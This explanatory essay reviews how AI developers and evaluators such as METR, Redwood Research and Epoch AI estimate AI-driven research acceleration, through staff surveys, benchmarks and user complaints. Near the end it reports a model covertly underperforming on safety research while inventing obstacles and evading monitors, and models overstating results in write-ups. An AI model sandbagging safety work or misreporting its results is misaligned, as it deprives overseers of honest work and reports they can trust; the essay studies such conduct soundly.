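| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 employees | At first 5 chose an answer above "unlikely" | 1.3x to 8x, average about 2.5x |
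| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 employees, and about 130 in a separate poll | 1 of 18 said it already could, and 4 saw a 50% chance after three months' work on the tools around it | Geometric mean about 4x |

Anthropic's study of 132 people covered its technical staff more broadly, while the Opus 4.5 figures came from heavy users. The rise from 1.5x to 4x therefore partly reflects who answered. The figures were also summarized differently. An average gives great weight to a few very high answers. A geometric mean gives them less weight because it multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so answers of 2x and 8x give 4x instead of 5x. The Decoder calls the 4x a median and reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. In comments on the Opus 4.5 figures that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk also suspected that staff had overestimated.

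### What METR found wrong with the Opus 4.6 survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6. The crucial survey question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% therefore had to give the same answer, although a 45% chance would be a good reason for stronger safeguards.

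Anthropic also sent direct messages to the five people who had chosen higher answers, and reported that these people had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Following up only on high answers can bias a result even if nobody applies pressure. If two people mistakenly choose too high an answer and two others choose too low an answer, the follow-up corrects only the high answers, which lowers the overall result.

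The survey's wording may have lowered the result further. Staff read in the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. If 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could still disagree.

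More fundamentally, METR doubted whether people can answer such questions at all, because developers in its own trial had badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. It was especially sceptical about asking people who had barely used a model what it might do with better tools.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. The evidence from public use is the argument from many failures, which works only after a release. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so many fewer people could have discovered what it could do.

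METR recommended that Anthropic offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let people enter any percentage, word the questions neutrally, survey more people, and state how long each person had used the model. In the report on its own survey, METR also advises AI companies to ask managers about value rather than employees about speed. It suspects that Anthropic's staff report speed gains on their current tasks, and Cadillac tasks inflate those gains.

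### From a productivity figure to the pace of research

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing the 4x figure without the question behind it. The figure could mean that the company would do equally well if its staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It could also mean that staff did last week's tasks four times as fast with AI, which is a much weaker claim. The post's guess for the stricter meaning is about 1.55x, with low confidence.

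Even a correct figure for staff would not directly give the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The post offers a rough formula. If L is how many times faster the staff effectively work and the computing power stays the same, then

pace of AI progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55

The fixed third represents progress from training models with more computing power. The exponent of 0.55 means that faster staff are partly held back by waiting for experiments.

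| How many times faster staff effectively work | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.3x |
| 4 | 1.8x |
| 5.3 | 2x |

On these assumptions, a true 4x would come close to Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic, however, calculated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the 4x it had observed. In Redwood's formula, a 40x gain would multiply the pace by more than five. The exponent in that formula is a guess, though, and the post describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. With a 4x gain, those values give 1.3x and 2.1x, one below a doubling and one above it. A more accurate survey would not settle the disagreement over how much a given productivity gain speeds up progress.

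Redwood Research and METR also differ on whom to ask. METR wants larger samples, while Redwood would rather survey employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of productivity, even if they are not typical. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it can't correct the error that arises when most people misunderstand the question. A small group of specialists may understand the question well but still share a mistaken view of AI.

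### Why companies might keep asking

METR still recommends surveys despite its criticisms of them. A five-minute poll of 130 people takes about 11 hours of staff time, whereas the developers' pay alone in METR's early 2025 trial came to roughly $74,000, at about two hours a task. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because the work done without AI takes comparatively longer.

Surveys can provide early evidence at low cost. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into an index and checks whether its models are improving faster than before. With Mythos Preview, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. But a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, which earlier models may have helped with, so it can't show how much the new model will speed up work on the next one. Employees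 who have used the new model for a few weeks can at least estimate that.

Records of work are another alternative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI coding tools became widely used, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the increase in code implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried gives a gain above 2x from coding agents alone. Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the code is doubtful because AI can write longer code than a person would.

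OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI noted that staff were using its programming agent more but also had more computing power, and either could have caused the rise.

### What the latest system cards use

In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic bases its judgement mainly on extensive daily use by its own staff. The model did not seem to them to be close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also uses the benchmark index and internal measures of acceleration, many of which it keeps confidential. It did not run the old automated tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion.

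Staff impressions therefore still matter a great deal, but outsiders are less able to check them. Once METR had described the lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey, anyone could see that it was too broad, but outsiders can't check in the same way how an official weighed many conversations with colleagues. The company acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that the basis for such a judgement is hard to explain to others.

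METR has since gained more access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR examined Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x.

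The evidence is hard for others to weigh. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross the threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

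METR (2026) also drew on people's accounts in its own tests of Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain.

### Asking a model to invent a training method

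Another way to find out whether a model can do research is to give it a research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to match the gain from a recent training method invented by people, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Of the two models that had not seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

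These results are consistent with high productivity figures from staff. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of her time thinking of methods and 90% building and testing them, and AI makes the building and testing ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time it used to, a speed gain of more than 5x, even though the model can't invent methods itself. Staff could truthfully report a large gain from a model that is far from able to replace them.

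Epoch AI's test is better evidence on whether a model can replace a researcher, because no person could supply the missing idea. But it covers only one problem, and as with other failures, the model might have produced more with different instructions or a larger budget. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* takes a similar approach with questions from unpublished papers and also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement, so Epoch AI's result is less likely to be due to an unusual choice of problem.

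The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. An employee who reads such a write-up without repeating the experiments may then overrate the model's usefulness in a survey.

### Faults that users noticed first

User reports can reveal a sudden drop in quality, even when they are little help in finding the limits of a model's ability. In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic investigated, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three separate faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third disrupted how the system chose the next piece of text.

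Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Misdirected requests at first made up only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, though the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If the fault lowered the success rate on that initial 0.8% from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by 0.24 points, far less than the margin of error of nearly three points on a 500-question test. But the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so an unlucky user could get one bad answer after another.

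In a similar case, Anthropic traced complaints about its programming agent to three changes in the product (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, April 2026). It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and told the model to write more briefly. Users were right that the product had become worse, but the underlying model had not become less capable.

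Employees' observations can help in the same way. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, behaviour that the company's automated monitors mostly missed. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described the work as improving capabilities. The higher score shows that the model could do more than it did on the safety tasks.

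### How often are complaints unfounded?

These cases are a biased sample, because a company has more reason to write about complaints that uncovered a fault than about those that didn't. None of the sources discussed here report what share of complaints prove unfounded, and some complaints have another explanation. In July 2023 Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied that GPT-4 had become worse and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily.

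A test that same month seemed to support the users. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), found that GPT-4 had gone from nearly always recognising prime numbers to hardly ever doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they added composite numbers, they found that the older version had mostly called everything prime and the newer one mostly called everything composite, so neither version had been good at the task.

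The number of complaints is hard to interpret without knowing the usual number. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and each week 1,000 of them complain that it has become worse even when nothing has changed. If a fault then affects 10,000 users and 5% of them complain, there are 500 more complaints. Two-thirds of the total are unfounded, but the total has risen by half, which is a good reason to investigate. A news story about declining quality could cause the same rise without any fault.

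Specific complaints are easier to check than vague ones. An engineer can search English answers for Thai characters, but has nothing to search for when a user says "it feels less intelligent." A company could take a random sample of complaints, run each user's request several times on both the current and previous systems, and have people compare the answers without knowing which system produced them. The share of complaints in which the older system did reliably better would give a rough estimate of how many were justified. This test would miss faults that affect only certain servers, unless the company repeated the requests on the servers that had handled them.
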